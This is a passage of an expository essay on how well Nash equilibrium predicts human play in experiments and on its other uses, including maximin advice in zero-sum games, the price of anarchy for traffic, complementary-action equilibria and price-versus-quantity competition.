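| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 0.22 | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.0269 | 0.71 | 76.5% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 0.92 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium did much worse than random guessing when measured by squared error. Completeness for the other models is the average of two scores, one based on squared error and one on R², but for Nash equilibrium it is the R² score alone. Averaging both scores would have put Nash equilibrium's completeness at about −35 percent.

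Much of this failure comes from leaving out the error term. If 70 percent of people choose an action that equilibrium predicts everyone will choose, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a guess of 50 percent. Quantal response equilibrium still assumes that players correctly anticipate one another but adds noise to their choices, and adding noise alone raises the score to 76.5 percent. Also adding risk aversion and letting players misjudge how noisy their opponents are brought both quantal response equilibrium and a level-2 model to 86 percent. In these games, the evidence against perfectly precise choices is much stronger than the evidence against equilibrium reasoning.

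Other work indicates that people do consider their opponents' payoffs, despite the 82 percent for the level-1 model, which ignores those payoffs. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) built a neural network that provably cannot both form beliefs about an opponent from the opponent's payoffs and respond to those beliefs. On its own, it predicted people's choices far worse than a network without this restriction. When they added players who reason about the restricted network's predictions, the difference disappeared.

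The 22 percent figure doesn't cover games like matching pennies, because Zhu and colleagues excluded every game without a pure equilibrium. They did include many games with several equilibria. Games in which neither player has a dominant action are rare in random draws, so the researchers generated extra ones. Judging by their figures, games of this kind make up about a third of the 1,208 games. Because each has at least one pure equilibrium, nearly all of them must have two pure equilibria and a mixed one, like battle of the sexes.

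The score could change considerably depending on how the researchers chose among those three equilibria. The preprint's supplement defines pure and mixed equilibria but gives no rule for choosing when a game has more than one. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used the same 2,416 game instances and found a correlation of 0.62 between Nash equilibrium and people's choices. The square of that correlation is 0.38, well above the preprint's R² of 0.22. The two studies may have treated games with several equilibria differently. Without a stated rule, a forecaster can't use either figure to judge how well equilibrium would predict play in a new battle of the sexes game.

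### A test with a selection rule

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, did use an explicit rule. In their games, two players each pick a whole number from a range. They usually earn points based on their own number, plus a bonus that depends on both numbers. In one game, players pick a number from 5 to 14, earn that number minus two, and each get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by varying the ranges, points and bonuses. They drew 1,500 at random and obtained 4,249 usable choices, about three per game, each from a different person.

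To get a single forecast, Manning and Horton used a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to select one symmetric equilibrium in each of 1,487 games. Only 467 of these games had a unique symmetric equilibrium, so the forecast depended on the procedure in the other 69 percent. One game had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. About 59 percent of the selected equilibria were pure. They set the error term at 20 percent for every game.

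They compared this forecast with a cognitive hierarchy model and with simulated players based on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They gave the simulated players written instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning, using the mixture of instructions that best matched people's choices in an earlier experiment on a related game. On average, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as equilibrium did, 1.48 times as much as cognitive hierarchy, and 1.22 times as much as random guessing.

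These ratios imply that random guessing also beat both theories, equilibrium by a factor of about 1.13 and cognitive hierarchy by about 1.21. The fixed error term partly explains this. In a game with ten numbers and a pure equilibrium, the equilibrium number has a predicted probability of 0.82 and each other number has 0.02, so equilibrium beats random guessing only if more than 43 percent of people pick the equilibrium number. The simulated players stayed ahead in tests with error terms from 5 to 30 percent, but equilibrium might have done better with a larger error term.

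The cognitive hierarchy model had a similar handicap. Manning and Horton set τ at 1.5, as Camerer and his colleagues had recommended, which implies that 22 percent of people choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown had estimated τ at between 0.51 and 0.59, which would raise that share to between 55 and 60 percent and make the forecasts much more cautious. So the result is weak evidence that equilibrium describes people better than cognitive hierarchy does. It is better evidence that a forecaster who meets an unfamiliar game, and has no data from similar ones, can do worse with a standard theory at its standard settings than with no theory.

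### Games with only a mixed equilibrium

A 2×2 game with no pure equilibrium has a single equilibrium, ties aside, and both players use both actions in it. An analyst can therefore score the equilibrium prediction without choosing among equilibria or adjusting zero probabilities. In Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric versions of matching pennies, the squared error of equilibrium is about a third lower than that of random guessing. All of the improvement comes from predicting the column players' choices. For the row players, equilibrium predicts an even split, as random guessing does, but within each version almost all of them chose the same action.

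Most of the rival models also predicted play better than equilibrium did in Wright and Leyton-Brown's 21 games that have only a mixed equilibrium. But quantal level-k, the best model overall, had no clear lead in those games.

Two studies from 2026 add evidence from people who played such games many times. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) tests a model that combines correlated equilibrium with mistakes, using the twelve games that Selten and Chmura's participants played for 200 rounds. In this model, a player can lose a limited amount by following the mediator's advice, and the prediction is the highest-entropy distribution that meets this condition. The model fits people's choices better than logit quantal response equilibrium does. However, Zhao and colleagues tuned both models to the same data they used to score them. Their model also has four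 adjustable numbers in each 2×2 game, while the data contain only three independent frequencies, so a close fit is not surprising.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested their models on data held back from tuning in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They analysed 129,087 choices by 411 people who played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve computer programs, searched for programs that could predict a person's next move. The programs it found predicted better than Nash equilibrium. The best ones track how well each move has done and what the opponent tends to do.

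This shows that people's moves are predictable, but it isn't a fair test of equilibrium between two players. Every computer opponent had a pattern that a player could exploit, so mixing evenly was not the best response. A player who exploited the pattern would do better than the equilibrium strategy, but their moves would count as evidence against the equilibrium forecast.

### First attempts and experienced players

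Defenders of equilibrium can object that the large comparisons mostly test initial play, in which people play a game for the first time, without feedback. Nash's mass-action interpretation, for example, assumes experienced players. If equilibrium describes only how people play after practice, it doesn't apply to their first attempt.

Models of how people play a game for the first time may predict experienced players' moves less well. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) tested a model of quick, shallow thinking on board games. The model explained people's moves better than the alternative models in 37 of 41 games, almost all of them new to the players. It did comparatively badly on tic-tac-toe, which most people already know. The study did not test Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium may not be the better model for experienced players.

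In games with pure equilibria, practice does seem to make equilibrium predictions more accurate. In Dal Bó and colleagues' 16 stag hunts, a forecast that everyone would choose the risk-dominant action would have been right for about 63 percent of choices in the first round and 79 percent in the fifteenth. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation that no equilibrium supported also faded with practice.

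Once players have had practice, better competing predictions also become available. After a few rounds, a forecaster can predict that a group will keep doing what it has been doing. That prediction would have been right for every group in van Huyck and colleagues' median-effort game. Equilibrium theory adds an explanation of why the groups stayed where they settled.

The evidence of convergence is weaker for mixed equilibria. Nash equilibrium came last in Selten and Chmura's comparison despite 200 rounds of practice. The rock-paper-scissors cycles at Zhejiang University did not slow with experience, and even professional tennis players switch direction too often. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept that equilibrium may have a larger role when people play repeatedly, but they cite an experiment by Seth Frey and Robert Goldstone as evidence against convergence.

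Repeated play against the same opponent is a further difficulty for equilibrium predictions. Shapira and colleagues compared language models before and after the additional training that makes them helpful and polite. In games played once, the models with this training gave predictions closer to Nash equilibrium and were usually more accurate about what people did. They were also more accurate in the first round of games with several rounds. As the players built up a history with each other, the models without the training became more accurate, and they predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons over these games as a whole. Shapira and colleagues attribute the change to reciprocity and retaliation.

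That finding counts against using the equilibrium of a single round to predict a long relationship. It is consistent with equilibrium in the repeated game, because the folk theorem allows reciprocity and retaliation as equilibrium behaviour. But the theorem also allows a great many other patterns, so a forecaster who uses the repeated game has far more equilibria to choose from.

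## What equilibrium analysis can do besides predict behaviour

Nash equilibrium often predicts poorly how people play a game the first time, and its predictions don't always improve as players gain practice. This doesn't trouble some game theorists, because they never meant equilibrium as a forecast. Others expect it to predict behaviour only under certain conditions, or use it for purposes that may not require anyone to play it, such as advising a player or judging how badly a road network could perform.

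### Understanding instead of forecasting

Robert Aumann argued in a 1985 article that a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, should be judged "more by what it does than by what it is", which the blogger yyasuda takes to be the article's main claim (*Aumann's survey*, 2005). Aumann conceded that the definition of Nash equilibrium leads to philosophical difficulties. In a passage that Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen quote, he valued it for applications that have "illuminated and established relations" between different aspects of strategic situations. The folk theorem, for example, applies the same reasoning to a cartel that keeps prices high and to neighbours who share a well. In both cases, cooperation can last only if the future matters enough compared with the immediate gain from cheating.

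Aumann also held that scientific theories are useful ways to organise thoughts and observations, and are not true or false. Syll, in *Science and the quest for truth*, objects that on this view it wouldn't matter whether tooth fairies exist. But the relations that interest Aumann can fail to hold. If people had cooperated as often in repeated games where no equilibrium supports cooperation as in games where one does, the folk theorem would have offered little insight into cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated much less when no equilibrium supported it. This kind of understanding still depends on a coarse prediction.

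Rubinstein (2001), in *A theorist's view of experiments*, gives up prediction more completely, calling it hopeless and pointless to test the predictions of economic models. He thinks experimenters should instead test whether people find the reasoning in a model acceptable. He also doubts that game theory gives useful advice, and writes that he has "yet to see a case" in which a game-theoretic model offered an insight that clearly should have influenced the real world.

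Rubinstein's *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (2026) compares a model to a story. The solution concept determines which endings are consistent with the beginning, and the paper argues that readers should judge the result by its originality, beauty and relevance. In one of its stories, an employer has 17 excuses to cut a governess's pay by one ruble each. He can use them one at a time, and she can quit at any point, which costs her 8.5 rubles and him 100. With eight or fewer excuses left, she would rather accept every cut than quit. With nine left, accepting one more cut would lead to losing all nine rubles, so she would quit, and he therefore stops. With all 17 left, she expects to lose only eight rubles before he stops, so in equilibrium she accepts the first eight cuts. But in the story she refuses the first one and leaves with a suitcase she has already packed.

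In his 1990 book *Game Theory and Economic Modelling*, David Kreps valued game theory as a precise language for describing who can do what, when, and with what information. He also listed its weaknesses, including its need for exact rules and its lack of a way to choose among several equilibria. He thought equilibrium matters when the players can all see an obvious way to play, because any such way has to be an equilibrium. If a couple always goes to the Bach concert, the equilibrium explains why neither of them changes plans. If they have no such custom, there is no particular reason to expect any of the three equilibria.

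Ken Binmore still predicts equilibrium, but only if the game is fairly simple, the incentives are adequate and people have enough time to learn by trial and error. He thinks people can reach equilibrium without reasoning their way to it, by copying habits and ideas that have served others well. Robert Sugden objects, as Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain, that a habit can spread because it works well with most other habits, yet serve some people badly because it works poorly with their other habits. The spread of successful habits therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who adopt them are rational.

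Economists have long wanted an account of how people reach equilibrium. In the article *Nash Equilibrium*, the historian of economics Nicola Giocoli (2004) argues that economists in the 1950s neglected Nash's idea mainly because it lacked one. According to a count he cites, Nash's first paper on equilibrium received only 63 citations from 1966 to 1983.

Binmore's conditions explain why players' first attempts might not match equilibrium, but they less easily explain why equilibrium predicted badly in Selten and Chmura's simple games even after long practice. The theory stays testable only if its defenders specify in advance what incentives and how much time would be enough, as with the complaint about low stakes that Smith considered.

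### Whether experiments can refute game theory

Harsanyi wrote in 1966 that game theory is a purely formal theory "lacking empirical content" until someone makes specific assumptions about people's preferences. On this view, a responder who rejects a small share of money shows only that the experimenter got the payoffs wrong. Guala (2005) argues instead, in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, that game theory is not a tautology, that redescribing people's preferences can't accommodate every result, and that experiments have refuted the theory.

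Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen present the argument as one about reciprocity, the tendency to return kindness or unkindness. How kind an action is depends on what else the person could have done, as Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher demonstrated in a 2003 article. A proposer could keep eight points and offer two, or choose one alternative split. When the alternative was five each, 44 percent of responders rejected the offer of two, but only 9 percent did when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten. The responders' payoffs evidently depended on what the proposer had passed up.

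Guala objects to simply assigning different payoffs in the two cases, because the standard method of deriving numerical payoffs requires people to have preferences over every combination of circumstances and consequences. If a consequence includes the proposer's unkindness, some combinations make no sense, such as receiving an unkind offer when the proposer had nothing kinder to offer.

This argument is a bigger problem for deriving payoffs than for defining equilibrium. A modeller can still assign a number to each complete sequence of moves and look for an equilibrium, but the numbers become hard to measure. Daniel Hausman pointed out that an experimenter can't learn how much a responder values revenge by offering her the same sums outside the game, because nobody has treated her unfairly there. The problem is probably minor in matching pennies, where players have little kindness to return.

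### Whether rationality requires equilibrium play

Even if people don't play an equilibrium, perhaps they ought to. Mathias Risse examined the main arguments for this view in 2000 and concluded that, in games played once, they either fail or apply very narrowly. One of these arguments is that only an equilibrium can be an agreement that players will keep without outside enforcement. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe his counterexample, shown here with names added for the actions:

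| | Push | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Push** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Yield** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the players agree that both will yield. This is not an equilibrium, because a player who pushes alone gets 4 instead of 3. But each may worry that the other will push for the same reason. Yielding guarantees at least 2, while pushing risks getting nothing, so both may keep the agreement.

The example works only if the players distrust each other. If a player thinks the other will yield with probability s, yielding has an expected payoff of 2 + s and pushing has one of 4s, so yielding is better only when s is below 2/3. Two players who fully trusted each other would both push, breaking the agreement. Still, Risse is right that rational players can end up outside equilibrium, in this case because each underestimates the chance that the other will yield.

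Another argument is that players can predict their opponents' choices by imagining themselves in the opponent's position. Hans Jørgen Jacobsen showed in 1996 that a player who does this, and who considers the opponent similar to herself, will arrive at beliefs that form an equilibrium. But in battle of the sexes, two players who do this may arrive at different equilibria. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen conclude that equilibrium has no general justification in games played once, although it can be justified in particular games, such as those in which players can eliminate all outcomes but one.

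### Equilibrium as advice in zero-sum games

In two-person zero-sum games, there is a much better reason to play an equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies, let p and q again be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so the row player's expected payoff is

2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If p is 1/2, the row player's expected payoff is zero whatever the column player does. If p is anything else, the column player can pick the side that makes it −|2p − 1|, which is a loss. The even mix is therefore the only strategy that guarantees the row player an expected payoff of at least zero. No strategy guarantees more, because the column player can also mix evenly and hold that payoff to zero.

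Zero is called the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has a value that each player can secure. A maximin strategy is one with the best possible worst case, and in these games the maximin strategies are exactly the equilibrium strategies. Giocoli notes that a player using such a strategy doesn't have to foresee what the opponent will do. The player also doesn't need to know which equilibrium the opponent has in mind, because equilibria in these games are interchangeable.

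The evidence that people don't play equilibrium therefore does not count against this advice. In Walker and Wooders' made-up tennis example, a server who serves left with probability 8/15, independently on each point, wins 65 percent of points whether the receiver guards left or right. But the server needs to know the chance of winning the point for each of the four combinations of serve and guard, and nobody knows these exactly in a real match.

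Playing the even mix for safety can also mean giving up winnings. On average, against someone who shows heads 90 percent of the time, the even mix earns the row player nothing, while always showing heads would earn 80 cents a round.

### Where the guarantee fails

Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may carry a risk that another strategy avoids without any loss in expected payoff. Aumann and Michael Maschler raised this problem in a 1972 article, *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*. It also arises in matching pennies if the row player wins two dollars instead of one when both coins show heads, while the column player still loses only one. In equilibrium, the row player shows heads half the time and the column player 40 percent of the time. The row player's maximin strategy is to show heads 40 percent of the time, which guarantees the same expected payoff as in equilibrium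 whatever the column player does. The equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that payoff.

| Row player's strategy | Expected payoff if column shows heads | If column shows tails | If column plays the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: heads 50% | $0.50 | $0.00 | $0.20 |
| Maximin: heads 40% | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The row player's maximin strategy guarantees an average of 20 cents, the same as the expected payoff in equilibrium. With the equilibrium strategy, the row player's expected payoff can fall to zero. The column player's equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of zero in equilibrium, but it loses an average of 20 cents if the row player always shows tails. The column player can guarantee an average of zero by playing heads and tails with equal probability.

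Both players therefore have a good reason to choose maximin, but if they expect each other to do so, they have a reason to change. A column player who expects the row player to show heads only 40 percent of the time should always show heads. A row player who foresees this should always show heads too, and win two dollars. If both players expect each other to play the equilibrium strategies, neither has a reason to change, but a row player who chooses the equilibrium strategy over maximin relies on a forecast of the column player's behaviour.

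Maximin is not always good advice either. In battle of the sexes, the row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 by going to Bach a third of the time. That is the same as the mixed equilibrium gives and less than either pure equilibrium gives.

Rubinstein worries that people who learn some game theory will treat equilibria as instructions. He suspected that students who had taken a game theory course would play mixed strategies even when doing so was clearly a mistake. He and several graduate students tested this at Tel Aviv University by asking students about scenarios before and after a course, but the results were inconclusive.

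### Limits on how bad an equilibrium can be

A planner who doesn't know which equilibrium drivers will reach may still be able to show that no equilibrium is very bad. In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring how bad the worst equilibrium is by a ratio now called the price of anarchy. For drivers, this is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time.

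Suppose two drivers each choose between a main road and a side road. The main road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes each if both do. The side road takes 20 minutes for one driver and 40 minutes each for two. Their total travel time is 40 minutes if both take the main road, 30 if they split up, and 80 if both take the side road.

It is an equilibrium for both drivers to take the main road, because a driver who switched to the side road would still spend 20 minutes. Splitting up is also an equilibrium, whichever driver takes the main road. In the mixed equilibria, one driver always takes the main road and the other chooses at random. Nobody can deduce from the travel times which equilibrium will occur, but the expected total travel time is between 30 and 40 minutes in all of them. The price of anarchy is 40/30, or 4/3.

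Two groups of researchers proved in 2005 that the price of anarchy is never above 5/2 in the pure equilibria of such games, however large the network, if travel times rise linearly with traffic. Suppose a road takes ax + b minutes when x drivers use it, where a and b are not negative. Let x be the number of drivers on the road in some equilibrium and y the number in the arrangement with the lowest total time. In equilibrium, no driver would save time by switching alone to the route they have in the best arrangement. A driver who switched would find at most x + 1 drivers on each road of the new route, including themselves. Adding this up over all drivers gives

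equilibrium total ≤ sum over all roads of y[a(x + 1) + b].

For whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The right-hand side is therefore at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of the equilibrium total. Subtracting 1/3 of the equilibrium total from both sides shows that 2/3 of the equilibrium total is at most 5/3 of the best total, so the equilibrium total is at most 5/2 of the best total.

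With two drivers, the total travel time in equilibrium is at most 75 minutes. If both drivers regularly took the side road, for a total of 80 minutes, either they would not be in equilibrium or the planner would have the travel times wrong.

The only property of equilibrium used in this proof is that no driver would gain by switching to one fixed route. That is also true on average in mixed and correlated equilibria, and in the long run for drivers who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's regret rule. Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that many price-of-anarchy bounds extend to these cases for this reason. The bound can therefore apply to average travel times even if traffic never settles.

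A limit of 5/2 is loose, though, because a city where drivers spend twice as long on the road as they need to would satisfy it. The limit also depends on how travel times rise with traffic, and if they can rise steeply enough, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large.

### The highest and lowest equilibria

When actions are complementary, meaning that each player wants to do more when others do more, some conclusions about a policy's effects also hold without a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

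Suppose six shops on a street each decide whether to open late. One will open regardless, one will open if at least two others do, and three will open if at least four others do. The last will stay closed even if all five others open. There are two pure equilibria, one with one shop open and one with five. The city then offers a grant for opening late, so each shop that depended on the others needs one fewer of them to open, and the last shop will open if all the others do. The equilibria now have two and six shops open, so both the lowest and the highest have risen.

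Donald Topkis developed the general theory behind this result in the 1970s, and Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Xavier Vives extended it around 1990. If every shop starts closed and shops open whenever they want to, the process ends at the lowest equilibrium. At each step the grant can only increase the number that want to open, so at least as many shops end up open as without it. If every shop starts open and shops close whenever they want to, the process ends at the highest equilibrium. The grant can only reduce the number that want to close, so again at least as many stay open.

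Equilibria in between can move the other way, as the middle equilibrium did in Echenique and Komunjer's model of the car market. The theorem also does not guarantee that more shops will open. If five shops were open before the grant and their owners then lost confidence in one another, the street could end up with two. To predict an increase, a forecaster must also assume that the shops start from the old equilibrium and adjust step by step. The grant would then move the street from one open shop to two, or from five to six.

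### Price competition and quantity competition

All these results depend on how the analyst defines the players' strategies, which are rarely specified in a real market. David Friedman, in *A Problem with Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates the difficulty with firms that sell identical goods. Suppose there are two firms, each unit costs $10 to make, and buyers want 100 − P units in total at a price of P dollars.

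If the firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns q₁(90 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response is q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. In equilibrium each firm produces 30 units, the price is $40, and each earns $900. If the firms choose prices instead, a firm charging more than $10 gives its rival a reason to charge slightly less and take every customer. The equilibrium price is then $10, and neither firm makes a profit.

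The difference comes from what the rival is assumed to hold fixed. Suppose each firm sells 30 units at $40. If the rival keeps its quantity fixed, a firm that sells one more unit lowers the price to $39 and earns 31 × 29 = $899, slightly less than the $900 it earned before. If the rival keeps its price fixed, a firm that charges $39 sells all 61 units that buyers want and earns 61 × 29 = $1,769. The rival can't keep both its price and its sales unchanged, so the analyst has to decide which one stays fixed. Friedman calls this choice "essentially arbitrary". He distinguishes it from the problem of several equilibria, because here the analyst has to define a strategy before knowing what the equilibrium is.

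In *What's wrong with game theory*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2005) considers this a general problem. He accepts that the rules define the strategies in chess, poker and auctions, but thinks most economic situations have no such rules. He concludes that game theory can offer insight but is unlikely, in most cases, to give definite and reliable predictions.

Defenders can reply that the setting often shows which definition is right, even without written rules. Farmers who have already planted their crops can't quickly change how much they will sell, so quantity is the natural choice. An online shop that can order as much stock as it needs chooses a price. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms can set prices and still reach the quantity equilibrium if they must first build capacity. In the example, if each firm can make only 30 units, a firm that cuts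 its price to $39 gains no extra sales, so the price stays at $40. Their result depends on an assumption about which customers buy from the cheaper firm when it can't serve everyone.

Many firms can adjust both price and output, so the reply doesn't cover every market. Where it does apply, the analyst should choose the definition before looking at prices, using evidence about how the firms operate. An analyst who chooses afterwards could count a price of either $10 or $40 as a successful equilibrium prediction.

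The difficulty is smaller when someone can choose the rules. Tracy W, commenting on Quiggin's post, points out that governments use game theory to design auctions and regulations, though the players then look for ways around them. Some rules remove the need to predict what others will do. If the highest bidder wins an auction but pays only the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them can do no better than bid that amount, whatever the others bid. But theory rarely settles a design by itself. Rubinstein quotes Alvin Roth and Robert Wilson, who both worked on real markets, as writing that mathematical models play a "less heroic, stand-alone role" in such work than in the theoretical literature.
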